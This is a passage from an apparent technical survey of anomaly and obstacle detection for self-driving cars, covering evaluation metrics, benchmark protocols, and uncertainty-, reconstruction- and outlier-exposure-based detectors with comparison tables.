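
| | AP | FPR95 | Mean sIoU | Mean PPV | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
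| RbA | 95.1 | 0.08 | 53.3 | 59.1 | 57.4 |
| Likelihood ratio | 92.0 | 0.20 | 62.9 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

PPV differs by 23 points and sIoU by 10, so stray or oversized regions probably account for much of the gap in F1. For instance, the 650 false pixels in the earlier example add no false alarms if they form a thin rim around the obstacle, but 13 if they are scattered across the road in patches of 50 pixels. The pixel measures are the same in both cases.

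A method can score well on component F1 and still fail too. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, the likelihood-ratio method has the best component F1 in the survey (72.6) and an AP of 83.7, but its FPR95 is 100 percent, meaning it reaches 95 percent recall only at a threshold that flags the entire road. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024), which introduced the method, describes the likely reason. The pretrained model looks for segments at evenly spaced points, and small objects between the points may get no segment of their own, in which case no threshold on the segment scores can recover them.

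Component F1 scores may also not be comparable across papers. For the detector that learned from stand-in objects, Chan and colleagues report 54.2 on RoadObstacle21 and Shoeb and colleagues report 48.5, even though their AP, sIoU and PPV values agree. The two papers presumably averaged F1 differently.

Recent work adds measures for other tasks. Delić and colleagues report AP over individual objects, using the OoDIS labels. They also report open IoU, which measures how well a method segments known classes and anomalies together when the threshold is set to catch 95 percent of anomalous pixels. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) combines component measures with a measure of how consistent the masks stay over a video.

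### Scoring only the road

RoadObstacle21 and LostAndFound score only the pixels inside a given road area. Chan and colleagues chose this rule for RoadObstacle21 because the aim is to check that the road ahead is clear, which an odd object behind a fence does not affect. The rule also makes the test easier. Blum and colleagues point out that objects are easier to tell from the road than from buildings, because objects and road differ strongly in texture.

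Results from the benchmark paper give an idea of how much easier the task is when detectors are scored only on the road, as they are in LostAndFound-NoKnown. The validation set of Fishyscapes Lost & Found comes from the same recordings but has labels for the whole image. The table gives the AP of five detectors on both datasets. SynBoost combines a reconstruction of the image with the network's uncertainty, and feature density is the detector from the Fishyscapes tests.

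| Detector | Road only | Whole image |
|---|---|---|
| SynBoost | 81.8 | 64.9 |
| Trained on stand-in objects | 77.9 | 44.3 |
| Feature density | 61.7 | 8.9 |
| Whole-image reconstruction | 57.1 | 5.1 |
| Softmax score | 30.1 | 5.6 |

The comparison is rough because the frames differ and anomalies make up a smaller share of the scored pixels in the whole-image set, which alone lowers AP. Still, AP falls to a seventh of its value for feature density, but only to about four fifths for SynBoost.

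de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, report a much steeper fall. They scored the full frames of LostAndFound, and the AP of their detector dropped from 87.5 to 0.2 while its FPR95 rose from 1.8 to 70.5 percent. de Martino and colleagues describe LostAndFound as completely labelled, but it has no labels beside the road, so their test counted oddities there, such as rubbish bins, as normal. This may explain part of the drop in AP. It can't explain the FPR95, since bins do not fill 70 percent of a street image. The detector must also have given high scores to large parts of the ordinary surroundings.

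A car could ignore alarms beside the road if it knew exactly where the road was. In the benchmark, people drew the road area and made sure it included the obstacles. Shoeb and colleagues note that in practice another network often predicts this area. If that network labels a crate as wall, the crate may fall outside the road area, and the car would ignore a correct alarm.

### Deleting small regions

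By default, the benchmark deletes predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels on RoadObstacle21 and 500 pixels on RoadAnomaly21 before computing the component measures. This removes specks that would otherwise count as false alarms. Entrants may submit their own masks instead.

Removing the filter lowers the component F1 of the detector trained on stand-in objects from 54.2 to 30.3 on RoadObstacle21 and raises its false alarms at τ = 0.5 from 158 to 758. For the road-filling detector, F1 falls from 40.2 to 9.3 and false alarms rise from 586 to 4,789. Shoeb and colleagues object that the filter benefits detectors with fragmented output and discards small detections, which are one of the main advantages of segmentation.

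Chan and colleagues say they based the size limits on the smallest labelled regions, but the smallest obstacle in RoadObstacle21 has 18 pixels, and the filter would delete even a perfect mask of it. So far, this has had little effect on the tested detectors. Without the filter, the detector trained on stand-in objects still misses 177 obstacles, and the road-filling detector misses 127 instead of 131. The filter would put a detector that could reliably find such small obstacles at a real disadvantage.

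A real system could apply the same filter, since deleting small regions needs no labels. Its developers would have to base the minimum region size on how large an obstacle appears in the image at braking distance, whereas the benchmark's 50-pixel limit is not based on this.

### Choosing the threshold with the test labels

Component measures require a mask, which comes from thresholding the detector's score map. The benchmark cannot use the same threshold for every detector, so by default it picks for each one the threshold that gives the best pixel-level F1, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), on the test set itself. This treats all detectors alike and doesn't penalise a good score map for a badly chosen threshold.

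Chan and colleagues checked whether the default threshold distorts the component results. For six detectors, they varied the threshold and compared the best component F1 with the F1 at the default. The largest gap was 4.1 points, for the softmax score on RoadObstacle21, so the default gives each detector close to its best F1.

The published scores are close to a best case because the threshold is chosen using the test labels, and a car has no labels for the road ahead. Shoeb and colleagues object that this procedure hides how sensitive some detectors are to the threshold. FPR95 depends on the test labels in a similar way, because finding the threshold where recall reaches 95 percent requires those labels.

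*Maskomaly* (Ackermann and Sakaridis, 2023) gives an example of a detector that reaches an AP of 95.5 on one image but still assigns high scores to large areas of normal scenery. The paper proposes the Maximal Detection Margin, the length of the longest unbroken range of thresholds between 0 and 1 at which the mask meets a required quality. On RoadAnomaly, with a required F1 of 60 percent, the margin is 25 percent of the range for the detector trained on stand-in objects and 67 percent for the paper's own detector. The detector trained on stand-in objects nevertheless has the higher AP, at 79.7 against 70.9.

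The margin has its own weakness, since it depends on how a detector spreads its scores between 0 and 1. Stretching the scores around the best threshold would widen the margin without changing the pixels' ranking, so AP would stay the same.

A more realistic test would set the threshold on separate labelled images and keep it unchanged during testing. But Chan and colleagues advise against tuning detectors on the 30 labelled images that come with RoadObstacle21, because those images show too few kinds of road surface and obstacle to represent the test set.

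## Reading novelty from an ordinary network's uncertainty

The easiest way to build an anomaly detector is to reuse an existing segmentation network. This approach assumes that a network is less certain about things absent from its training data. The network's outputs can provide an anomaly score for each pixel without new training, images of unknown objects or changes to the known-class segmentation. Researchers tried this early, mostly with scores borrowed from image classification, where a network assigns one label to a whole image.

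### Probabilities and logits

Two scores, the maximum softmax score and the entropy, use only a pixel's softmax probabilities, p₁ to p₁₉:

s = 1 − maxₖ pₖ

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and log 19, or 2.94, when all classes are equally likely. Both scores rely on the network spreading its probability over several classes when an object is unknown. The crate pixel described earlier, with 92 percent for road, has an entropy of only 0.38.

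The maximum logit score skips the softmax:

s = −maxₖ zₖ

The maximum-logit score is based on the assumption that a familiar object produces strong support for at least one class, and an unknown object only weak support for all of them. Suppose there are three classes, and two pixels have logits of (8, 6, 1) and (3, 1, −4). Each of the second pixel's logits is 5 lower than the first's, so softmax gives both pixels the same probabilities, with a maximum of 0.88. But their maximum logits are 8 and 3, so the maximum-logit score ranks the second pixel as more anomalous.

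Softmax can also make a familiar object look anomalous. A van that could pass for a car or a truck might have logits of (8, 8, 1). Its highest probability is 0.50, which gives it a softmax anomaly score of 0.50, higher than the 0.12 for the pixel with weak support for every class. The maximum logit score correctly ranks the van as less anomalous than that pixel. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* proposed this score after finding that similar classes split the probability between them. On StreetHazards, the maximum logit reached an AP of 10.6, compared with 6.6 for the softmax score.

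None of these scores helps when the network strongly supports the wrong class. Angus and colleagues show a motor rickshaw that two networks labelled as a car, with about the same entropy as the real cars around it. In another of their images, a flooded road was labelled as road and got a low anomaly score.

### Ignorance and ambiguity

A network may split evenly between two classes because the pixel is ambiguous, like the van, or because it never learned what the object is. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, and more training data would not remove it. They call the second kind epistemic. Only epistemic uncertainty indicates novelty, but the entropy of a single network's prediction does not separate the two.

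An ensemble is one way to try. Developers train several networks with the same design from different random starting weights and compare their predictions. On an ambiguous pixel, all the networks should report a split. On an unfamiliar one, they should disagree, because nothing in training forced them to agree. The mutual information measures this disagreement:

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

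For example, if two networks both give road and wall 50 percent each, the average prediction and each network's own prediction have an entropy of 0.69. The mutual information is therefore zero. If one network gives road 100 percent and the other gives wall 100 percent, the average prediction is the same, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of zero, so the mutual information is 0.69.

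Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. If dropout stays on after training, repeated runs on the same image give different predictions, which can be compared like those of an ensemble.

In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate, and Shoeb and colleagues note that they often rise and fall together. The method also works only if the networks disagree about unknown objects. Networks trained on the same images may all learn to label a flat, grey-brown patch in the lane as road, and then they will not disagree about a crate that looks like one.

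### Why outlines and distant areas light up

Score maps from these methods usually show bright lines around ordinary objects, because the exact position of an edge is ambiguous even when nothing there is new. Where a road meets a sidewalk, the network's prediction changes from one class to the other, and somewhere in between the two are equally likely. With logits for road and sidewalk of (8, 2) on the road, (7, 7) at the kerb and (2, 8) on the sidewalk, the softmax score rises from almost zero to 0.50 and falls back again.

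In this example, the maximum logit only falls from 8 to 7, because one class's logit rises as the other's falls. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* suggests that this effect may be why the maximum logit gives fewer false alarms at outlines, although it still gives many.

Distant areas are difficult because a faraway car or person covers only a few pixels, which give the network little information. Angus and colleagues found high scores at the far end of an ordinary Cityscapes street and in the shade of a building. They suggest that scores that work on whole images do worse on pixels because a shadow or a half-hidden car disrupts many pixels but rarely changes the label of the whole image. They also tried to remove the bright outlines with standard image filters, but the gain was only about 0.001.

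### Correcting for the predicted class

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized Max Logits*, had more success with outlines after first correcting another fault. The maximum logit has a different typical range for each class, so an obstacle labelled as road can have a higher value than a perfectly normal train. They therefore measured the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the maximum logit over all training pixels assigned to each class. The standardised maximum logit of a new pixel with predicted class c is

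S = (maxₖ zₖ − μ_c) / σ_c

and the anomaly score is −S. Suppose road pixels have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2, and train pixels have a mean of 11. A crate labelled as road with a maximum logit of 14 is three standard deviations below normal, while a train pixel at 11 is exactly average. The raw score would have ranked the train as more anomalous. The correction assumes that the ranges measured in training still hold on the road where the car is driving.

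Two clean-up steps follow. The first replaces scores near boundaries between predicted classes with the average of neighbouring scores farther from the boundary. The second smooths the whole score map. The table shows the effect of each step on the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, using the same network throughout.

| Score | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 6.0 | 45.6% |
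| Entropy | 13.9 | 44.9% |
| Maximum logit | 18.8 | 38.1% |
| Standardised maximum logit | 27.6 | 15.5% |
| + outline correction | 31.6 | 14.6% |
| + smoothing | 36.6 | 14.5% |

Standardising accounts for nearly all of the fall in false positives. The two clean-up steps also depend on it. They lowered AP by 1.5 points when applied to raw maximum logits, probably because they average values that are not comparable across classes.

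Jung and colleagues also measured how false alarms would affect ordinary segmentation. They set each method's threshold to catch 95 percent of the obstacle pixels, then applied it to normal Cityscapes images, where every flagged pixel loses its known-class label. Mean IoU over the known classes, the usual measure of segmentation quality, fell from 80.3 percent to 19.2 with the softmax score and 26.2 with the maximum logit, but only to 68.7 with their full method.

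Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothing could remove small obstacles as if they were noise. Their filter gives a pixel's own score only about 16 percent of the weight and takes the rest from points at least six pixels away. For an obstacle less than six pixels across, most of the smoothed score therefore comes from the road around it. On the web photographs of RoadAnomaly, the method raised AP only from 24.4 with the plain maximum logit to 25.8. The scenes there look less like Cityscapes, so the class averages may no longer fit.

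### Distances and gradients

Other scores look at a network's features, the list of numbers it computes for each pixel just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an image's features f lie from those of the nearest known class:

s = min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how features vary around these averages. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to the normal variation in that direction. Using it assumes that each class forms a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) cluster and that all the clusters have the same shape. Such clusters would lead to a softmax classifier, but a network can have a softmax classifier without them.

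The distance worked well on whole images. Lee and colleagues trained a network on small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, then tested it with pictures of house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of the familiar images, the softmax score detected 32 percent of the house numbers, and the plain distance detected 55 percent. Combining several layers and slightly altering each input raised this to 96 percent. The pixel version that Chan and colleagues describe uses only one layer, so the road benchmark did not test the strongest version of the method.

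The clusters are also less plausible on roads, where one class has to cover smooth asphalt, cobblestones and painted markings. The Mahalanobis score is also slow to compute. Chan and colleagues needed 64 seconds per image for it, compared with 1.2 seconds for the softmax score on the same graphics card.

Maag and Riedlinger (2023), in *Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, start from the gradients that correct a network's weights in training. A well-trained network needs little correction on familiar data, so a large gradient might indicate something new. A gradient requires a correct label, which a new image doesn't have, so they substitute a label that gives every class an equal share. For a network with C classes, their score is the size of the resulting gradient in the last layer:

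s = ((C − 1) / C) · ‖p‖ · ‖f‖

The bars denote the size of a vector, which their benchmark entry computes as (Σ √|xₖ|)². With 19 classes, ‖p‖ is 1 for a certain prediction, 19 for an evenly spread one and about 3 for the crate pixel. The score therefore combines the spread of the probabilities with the strength of the features. It differs from the gradient used in ordinary training, which would be zero for an evenly spread prediction, so the training argument explains the score only loosely. Computing the score adds about 1 percent to the running time.

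### Results on road obstacles

The table shows how these scores perform on the two main obstacle datasets. The entropy and gradient results come from Maag and Riedlinger, and the rest come from Chan and colleagues.

| Score | RoadObstacle21 AP | FPR95 | LostAndFound-NoKnown AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 15.7 | 16.6% | 30.1 | 33.2% |
| Entropy | 20.6 | 16.3% | 52.0 | 30.0% |
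| Mahalanobis distance | 20.9 | 13.1% | 55.0 | 12.9% |
| Gradient norm | 16.5 | 19.7% | 69.3 | 9.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.7 | 50.6% | 36.2 | 36.0% |
| Ensemble | 1.1 | 77.2% | 2.9 | 82.0% |

Chan and colleagues concluded in 2021 that methods designed for image classification "do not generalize well to anomaly and obstacle segmentation". They attributed the weakness of the Mahalanobis distance, like that of feature density, to domain shift. The table fits that explanation, since the Mahalanobis distance and the gradient norm are far better than the softmax score on LostAndFound-NoKnown but lose most of that advantage on RoadObstacle21.

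The poor results for dropout and the ensemble are more surprising, since these methods were meant to isolate ignorance. Later listings give dropout a slightly higher AP of 4.9 on RoadObstacle21, still far below the softmax score. Part of the gap may come from the underlying networks, since Chan and colleagues ran dropout on one with an mIoU of 80.3 percent on Cityscapes and the softmax score on one with 90.3 percent. When *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* compared the two on the same architecture, dropout had a slightly higher AP on both datasets, although its FPR95 on StreetHazards was 79 percent, against 34 percent for the softmax score. In tests on motor rickshaws, Angus and colleagues likewise found that mutual information was among the worst scores on one network and the best on another. These results make dropout a poor choice for a system that has to work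 on any given network, though they don't show that the idea behind it is wrong.

### What a stronger network adds

The simplest scores remain attractive for a car because they need so little computation. In Jung and colleagues' tests, standardising the maximum logit added less than a millisecond per image to the 61 milliseconds for segmentation, and the clean-up steps added about 14 more. Dropout multiplies the computation by the number of runs.

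Better networks also improve the scores. Shoeb and colleagues tested the maximum logit on a segmentation network built on DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained on images without labels. It reached an AP of 42.7 and an FPR95 of 4.3 percent on RoadObstacle21, and an AP of 60.2 on LostAndFound-NoKnown.

The jump from 15.7 to 42.7 overstates the new network's contribution, because the scoring method also changed. Entropy was used with both networks, so it allows a closer comparison. Its AP on RoadObstacle21 rose from 20.6 with the older network to 42.7 with DINOv2, but on LostAndFound-NoKnown it fell from 52.0 to 36.9, even though FPR95 halved to 15 percent. The clearest gain was therefore on the dataset that looks least like Cityscapes. Detectors that learn from examples of unknown objects still did much better. When Shoeb and colleagues trained the DINOv2 network to give uncertain predictions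 on stand-in objects, AP on RoadObstacle21 rose to 81.5.

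## Comparing the image with a reconstruction of the normal road

When a network labels a crate as road with 92 percent probability, its low uncertainty is little indication of the mistake, but software can still check the label against the photograph. It generates a picture of the scene as it would look if every label were right, then looks for places where the picture and the photograph differ. The generated picture should show road where the photograph shows the crate.

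Earlier detectors reconstructed the photograph directly with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and expands it again. Lis and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on ordinary streets mostly produces a lower-quality copy of any image, obstacles included, although in theory it should fail on a strange object. Their own detector, Image Resynthesis, rebuilds the image from the class map, which cannot represent a crate. *Road Obstacle Detection Method Based on an Autoencoder with Semantic Segmentation* (Ohgushi, 2020) uses a similar design, with the class map as the middle layer of an autoencoder.

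### One crate through Image Resynthesis

1. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. The crate's pixels get the label road, so the class map shows an unbroken lane.
2. A generator turns the class map into a realistic street image. It learned to do this in competition with a second network that tried to tell its images from real photographs. Where the crate stands, the map says only "road", so the generator fills in asphalt.
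3. A discrepancy network compares the photograph, the generated image and the class map. It extracts features from both images with VGG, a network pretrained on general photographs, and measures how well they match at several scales.
4. The output is the anomaly score map. It should be high where the photograph has planks and the generated image has asphalt.

The discrepancy network has to learn which differences between the two images matter, because subtracting one from the other would also pick up harmless differences. The class map contains no colours, so a red car may turn blue in the reconstruction, and a painted arrow may vanish because it has the same label as the asphalt around it. Lis and colleagues trained the network without any unknown objects. They took correct class maps from Cityscapes, gave randomly chosen objects a wrong label and generated images from the altered maps.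 The network then learned to mark the objects with changed labels.

The method depends on wrong labels producing a reconstruction that visibly differs from the original image. In two of the failures that Lis and colleagues show, the segmentation network labelled animals as people and a load of hay as vegetation, and the discrepancy network missed both. They point out that the class map still contains an obstacle in such cases, which is a reasonable defence as long as the car avoids objects with those labels. The detector also wrongly flagged an unusual fence and a dark sky, although both belong to known classes.

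### SynBoost adds uncertainty

A network can also split an unknown object into several classes. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* shows a dog that a network labelled as a patchwork of person, vegetation and terrain. The generator turns such a label map into a muddled patch that is hard to compare with the input image. But the network's predictions are usually uncertain in these regions, so uncertainty can help detect objects that resynthesis handles poorly.

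The paper's detector, SynBoost, therefore gives its comparison network three extra maps. One is the entropy, and another is the softmax distance, computed from the two highest class probabilities p₁ and p₂:

D = 1 − p₁ + p₂

The third map is the difference between the VGG features of the photograph and those of the generated image. For the crate pixel, D is only about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both uncertainty maps would miss the crate, so detecting it would depend on the image comparison. Finally, SynBoost takes a fixed-weight average of the three maps and the comparison network's output.

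SynBoost also changed the training of its comparison network, using the void regions of Cityscapes as examples of anomalies in addition to objects with swapped labels. The table shows the effect of each change on the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, averaged over five training runs.

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Image Resynthesis, rebuilt with newer networks | 6 | 48% |
| SynBoost's comparison network, swapped labels only | 15 | 63% |
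| + void regions in training | 39 | 64% |
| + uncertainty maps as input | 58 | 66% |
| + final averaging | 55 | 40% |

Using the void regions raised AP the most, by 24 points. Resynthesis normally needs no examples of unknown objects, and the paper acknowledges that using these regions gives up that advantage.

### Erasing the road and refilling it

A generator trained on Cityscapes produces asphalt like that in Cityscapes, even when the car is on gravel. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* avoids this with inpainting, which fills a hole in an image from its surroundings, so a hole in a gravel road is filled with gravel.

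The method erases the road inside a window of 200 by 200 pixels and fills it in using a surrounding area of 400 by 400 pixels. If the window covers only half of the crate, the inpainting network may complete the crate from the visible half. The windows therefore overlap by 70 percent, so at least one probably covers the whole object, and the method averages the results. A discrepancy network then compares the refilled road with the photograph. The researchers trained this network on Cityscapes images after pasting small images of people, vehicles and traffic signs onto the road.

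The paper also reports results without inpainting. On its own daylight scenes, the full method reached an AP of 84.7. AP fell only to 81.9 when the discrepancy network received two copies of the same photograph. Replacing the inpainted road with an image generated from the class map lowered AP to 69.9, so a poor reconstruction was worse than none. Most of the performance evidently came from training on pasted objects, but inpainting mattered more in unfamiliar conditions. On images taken during snowfall, AP was 55.3 with inpainting and 31.7 without it.

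The detector searches only the road area, so it can miss obstacles if that area is marked incorrectly. On the hidden Fishyscapes Lost & Found images, its FPR95 was 1.0 percent with a hand-drawn road area but 99.1 percent with one predicted by a segmentation network, because some obstacles fell outside the predicted area. The paper argues that these misses are harmless, since a car would not drive outside the predicted road.

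### JSRNet learns what road looks like

In *Road Anomaly Detection by Partial Image Reconstruction with Segmentation Coupling*, Vojir, Sipka and colleagues (2021) introduced JSRNet, a detector that attaches a small decoder to an existing segmentation network. It compresses the network's features into four channels and reconstructs the photograph from them. Instead of generating a complete street, JSRNet is trained to reconstruct the road well and everything else badly.

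JSRNet measures the quality of the reconstruction with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares matching windows of 11 by 11 pixels, u and v:

SSIM(u, v) = (2μᵤμᵥ + c₁)(2σᵤᵥ + c₂) / ((μᵤ² + μᵥ² + c₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + c₂))

Here μ is the mean brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, σᵤᵥ is the covariance of the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. Identical windows have an SSIM of 1. Training raises SSIM on road pixels and lowers it elsewhere, so 1 − SSIM can serve as an anomaly score. A final small network combines this score with the 19 logits.

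In ordinary street images, the road is nearly always at the bottom, and a network could learn that position instead of what road looks like. Vojir and colleagues therefore trained JSRNet on images that each had up to ten random polygons pasted onto the road. Each polygon was filled with plain colour or with texture from elsewhere in the image. Without the polygons, the average AP over their four test datasets fell from 82.9 to 60.9. They report that JSRNet still raised false alarms on long cracks and lane markings.

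### DaCUP compares the road with itself

JSRNet's four channels have little capacity to represent asphalt, gravel and cobblestones at once. Vojíř and Matas (2023), in *Image-Consistent Detection of Road Anomalies as Unpredictable Patches*, tested this by adding American street images from BDD100K to the Cityscapes training data. With the extra data, JSRNet's AP fell from 56.2 to 52.2 on RoadObstacle21 images that they had labelled themselves.

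Their detector, DaCUP, replaces the four channels with an embedding, a list of numbers for each image location. Training compares a road location a with another road location p and a non-road location n:

L = max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + m, 0)

This loss is zero once the distance from a to n exceeds the distance from a to p by at least the margin m. Different road surfaces can form separate clusters, because each location needs only some similar road nearby. With the embedding, the same extra data raised AP from 48.4 to 78.5.

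DaCUP then averages the embeddings of everything in the current image that looks like road and measures how far each location's embedding is from that average. On a wet brick road, the average is based on the wet brick itself, so ordinary parts of the surface get a low score even if no training image showed brick. In a test with less training data, using this distance raised AP from 63.0 to 80.5.

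DaCUP's last addition is an inpainting filter, which erases only the regions that already look suspicious and refills them from their surroundings. A lane marking should reappear because the rest of the line is still visible, but a crate should be replaced by road. The filter raised AP further, to 86.1.

Vojíř and Matas also attached a simpler version of the filter to other detectors. It raised the softmax score's AP from 11.8 to 41.3 and SynBoost's from 68.4 to 75.5. They chose the filter's threshold separately for each detector, which may account for part of the gain. On a benchmark for boats, the filter lowered F1 in the zone closest to the boat from 86.0 to 73.6. The inpainting network had not been trained on marine images.

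### Measuring noise instead of comparing pictures

DOoD, a more recent detector, uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from normal data. During training, random noise ε of strength σ turns a normal example x into x̃ = x + σε, and the model learns an estimate ε̂ of that noise. The estimate also shows in which direction x̃ would become more probable:

∇ log p(x̃) ≈ −ε̂ / σ

Statisticians call this gradient the score. According to Shoeb and colleagues, DOoD computes a value for each pixel from the denoising score. The model should estimate the noise well on familiar content and badly on an unfamiliar object such as a crate, so the detector does not need a finished reconstruction to compare with the photograph.

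### Unstable results

The table combines results from Vojíř and Matas with those from Shoeb and colleagues. Some values differ slightly from those first published with the benchmark. Vojíř and Matas measured the times on images of 1280 by 720 pixels.

| Detector | RoadObstacle21 AP | FPR95 | LostAndFound-NoKnown AP | FPR95 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Resynthesis | 37.7 | 4.7% | 57.1 | 8.8% | 0.65 |
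| Road inpainting | 54.1 | 47.1% | 82.9 | 35.8% | not given |
| SynBoost | 71.3 | 3.2% | 81.7 | 4.6% | 1.62 |
| JSRNet | 28.1 | 28.9% | 74.2 | 6.6% | 0.09 |
| DaCUP | 81.5 | 1.1% | 81.4 | 7.4% | 0.80 |
| DOoD | 64.3 | 2.6% | 79.5 | 3.7% | not given |

JSRNet beats Image Resynthesis by 17 points on LostAndFound-NoKnown but trails it by almost 10 on RoadObstacle21. This weakness was not apparent in the JSRNet paper, where Vojir and colleagues reported an AP of 73.9 or 84.0, depending on the version, on 105 images that make up about a third of RoadObstacle21. The other 222 images, which have a wider range of road surfaces, are presumably where JSRNet does worse.

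The two versions differed only in how long the underlying segmentation network was trained and the size of its training images. The version that was 10 points better on those 105 images was 7 points worse on Fishyscapes Lost & Found.

DaCUP is the exception, with an AP of about 81 on both datasets. But its component F1 is only 46.0 on RoadObstacle21, and Vojíř and Matas name small, distant objects as its main weakness. They suspect the embedding's resolution is too coarse.

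### Several networks for every frame

Shoeb and colleagues consider reconstruction methods hard to run in real time because these methods segment the image, generate a second image and then compare the two. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the same criticism.

On an older graphics card, SynBoost took 1,514 milliseconds per image, but 1,256 of these went to segmentation, which a car needs anyway. The other steps took 258 milliseconds, still too long for a camera that delivers ten frames per second. A version with lighter networks took 175 milliseconds in total, but its AP on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images was 36, compared with 55 for the full version. Reconstruction can be fast if the detector rebuilds only the road and reuses the segmentation network's features. JSRNet does this and takes 90 milliseconds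 per image.

### Factory inspection methods on simulated roads

Factories use similar detectors, trained only on images of flawless products, to find scratches and dents. In *AD4AD*, Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) tested eight such detectors on AnoVox, a dataset of road scenes made with the CARLA simulator. They used a version with 1,850 frames from ten scenes and trained the detectors on normal frames without labels. Only about 15 percent of all frames contain an anomaly, so researchers can also use AnoVox to test for false alarms on clear roads, which they cannot do with RoadObstacle21.

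Most of the eight methods do not reconstruct anything. PatchCore, for instance, stores features of normal image patches and measures how far a new patch's features are from the nearest stored ones. Dinomaly reconstructs features instead of pixels. A fixed, pretrained transformer computes the features, and a decoder learns from normal images to reproduce them. Dinomaly reports an anomaly where the decoder fails.

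Genilotti and colleagues combined the detectors with up to four pretrained networks of different sizes and measured running time on an Intel i5 processor as a stand-in for a car's computer. The table gives a selection of the results. F1 measures how well a method decides whether a frame contains an anomaly, and AP measures how well it locates the anomaly.

| Detector and network | Frame F1 | Pixel AP | Memory | Time per image |
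|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly, DeiT-Small | 94 | 66 | 149 MB | 45 ms |
| Dinomaly, DeiT-Tiny | 93 | 66 | 38 MB | 19 ms |
| CFA, WideResNet | 86 | 68 | 148 MB | 195 ms |
| PatchCore, WideResNet | 97 | 9 | 184 MB | 333 ms |
| PaDiM, WideResNet | 91 | 28 | 3,900 MB | 24,000 ms |
| PaDiM, MobileNet | 81 | 46 | 13 MB | 45 ms |

PatchCore nearly always detected when a frame contained an anomaly but could hardly locate it. Genilotti and colleagues attribute the poor localisation to its store of patches, which doesn't record where in the image each patch belongs. The small version of Dinomaly located anomalies as well as the larger one with a quarter of the memory. It takes 19 milliseconds per image, which would allow about 50 frames per second, so it appears small and fast enough to run in a vehicle.

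It is unclear whether Dinomaly is accurate enough. The F1 values are a best case, because Genilotti and colleagues chose each threshold on the test images. The normal training frames and the test frames also come from the same simulator, so the results give little evidence of how Dinomaly would handle unfamiliar road surfaces, which JSRNet handled badly. Even in simulation, Dinomaly tended to miss tiny or distant objects and sometimes marked the wrong places on curves.

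## Training on pasted-in stand-in objects

Much of the success of SynBoost and the road-erasing detector came from their training examples. Outlier exposure relies on such examples alone. Developers take objects from an unrelated photo collection, add them to the training data and train the segmentation network to treat them as unknown.

### Preparing the stand-ins

The objects usually come from COCO or ADE20K, two collections of everyday photographs with outlined objects. In *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020) discarded all COCO images that were small or contained a Cityscapes class, such as a person or a car, which left 46,751 photographs. They added 297 of these photographs, whole, to each pass through the 2,975 Cityscapes training images.

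Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, argue against using complete photographs. Nearly all the labelled pixels in such an image are unknown, which makes training unstable, and the street around the object is missing. They instead cut each object out along its outline and paste it into a Cityscapes scene. With a mask m that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the new image is

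x = (1 − m) · street image + m · object photograph

The labels follow the same rule, so a pasted sofa is labeled unknown and the road around it is still labeled road. Recent detectors still use the technique, including the one in *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025). *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* argues that the extra training makes such detectors harder to add to an existing system.

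### Training the network to be uncertain

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk start with a trained network and continue training it with a loss that has two parts:

L = (1 − λ) · E[−log p_y] + λ · E[−(1/19) Σₖ log pₖ]

The left part is the ordinary loss, averaged over street pixels, where y is the correct class. The right part is an average over stand-in pixels and is lowest when all 19 classes have the same probability, which is also when the entropy is highest. The weight λ was 0.9 in the main experiments.

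If the crate pixel from the first section, with its 92 percent for road, were a stand-in, the right part of the loss would be 6.3. The lowest possible value is log 19, or 2.94, so training would lower the logit for road and raise those of the unlikely classes. This is meant to make the network uncertain about objects it was never trained on, too.

On LostAndFound, this training raised the AP of the entropy score from 46 to 76 and lowered FPR95 from 35 to 9 percent. The mIoU on the known classes fell by less than one point. This is the detector described in earlier sections as trained on stand-in objects.

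Shoeb and colleagues repeated the comparison on their DINOv2 network. The architecture and entropy score are the same in both rows of the table, and no second model filters out false regions.

| Training | RoadObstacle21 AP | FPR95 | Component F1 | LostAndFound-NoKnown AP | FPR95 | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.7 | 4.3% | 15.0 | 36.9 | 14.9% | 30.4 |
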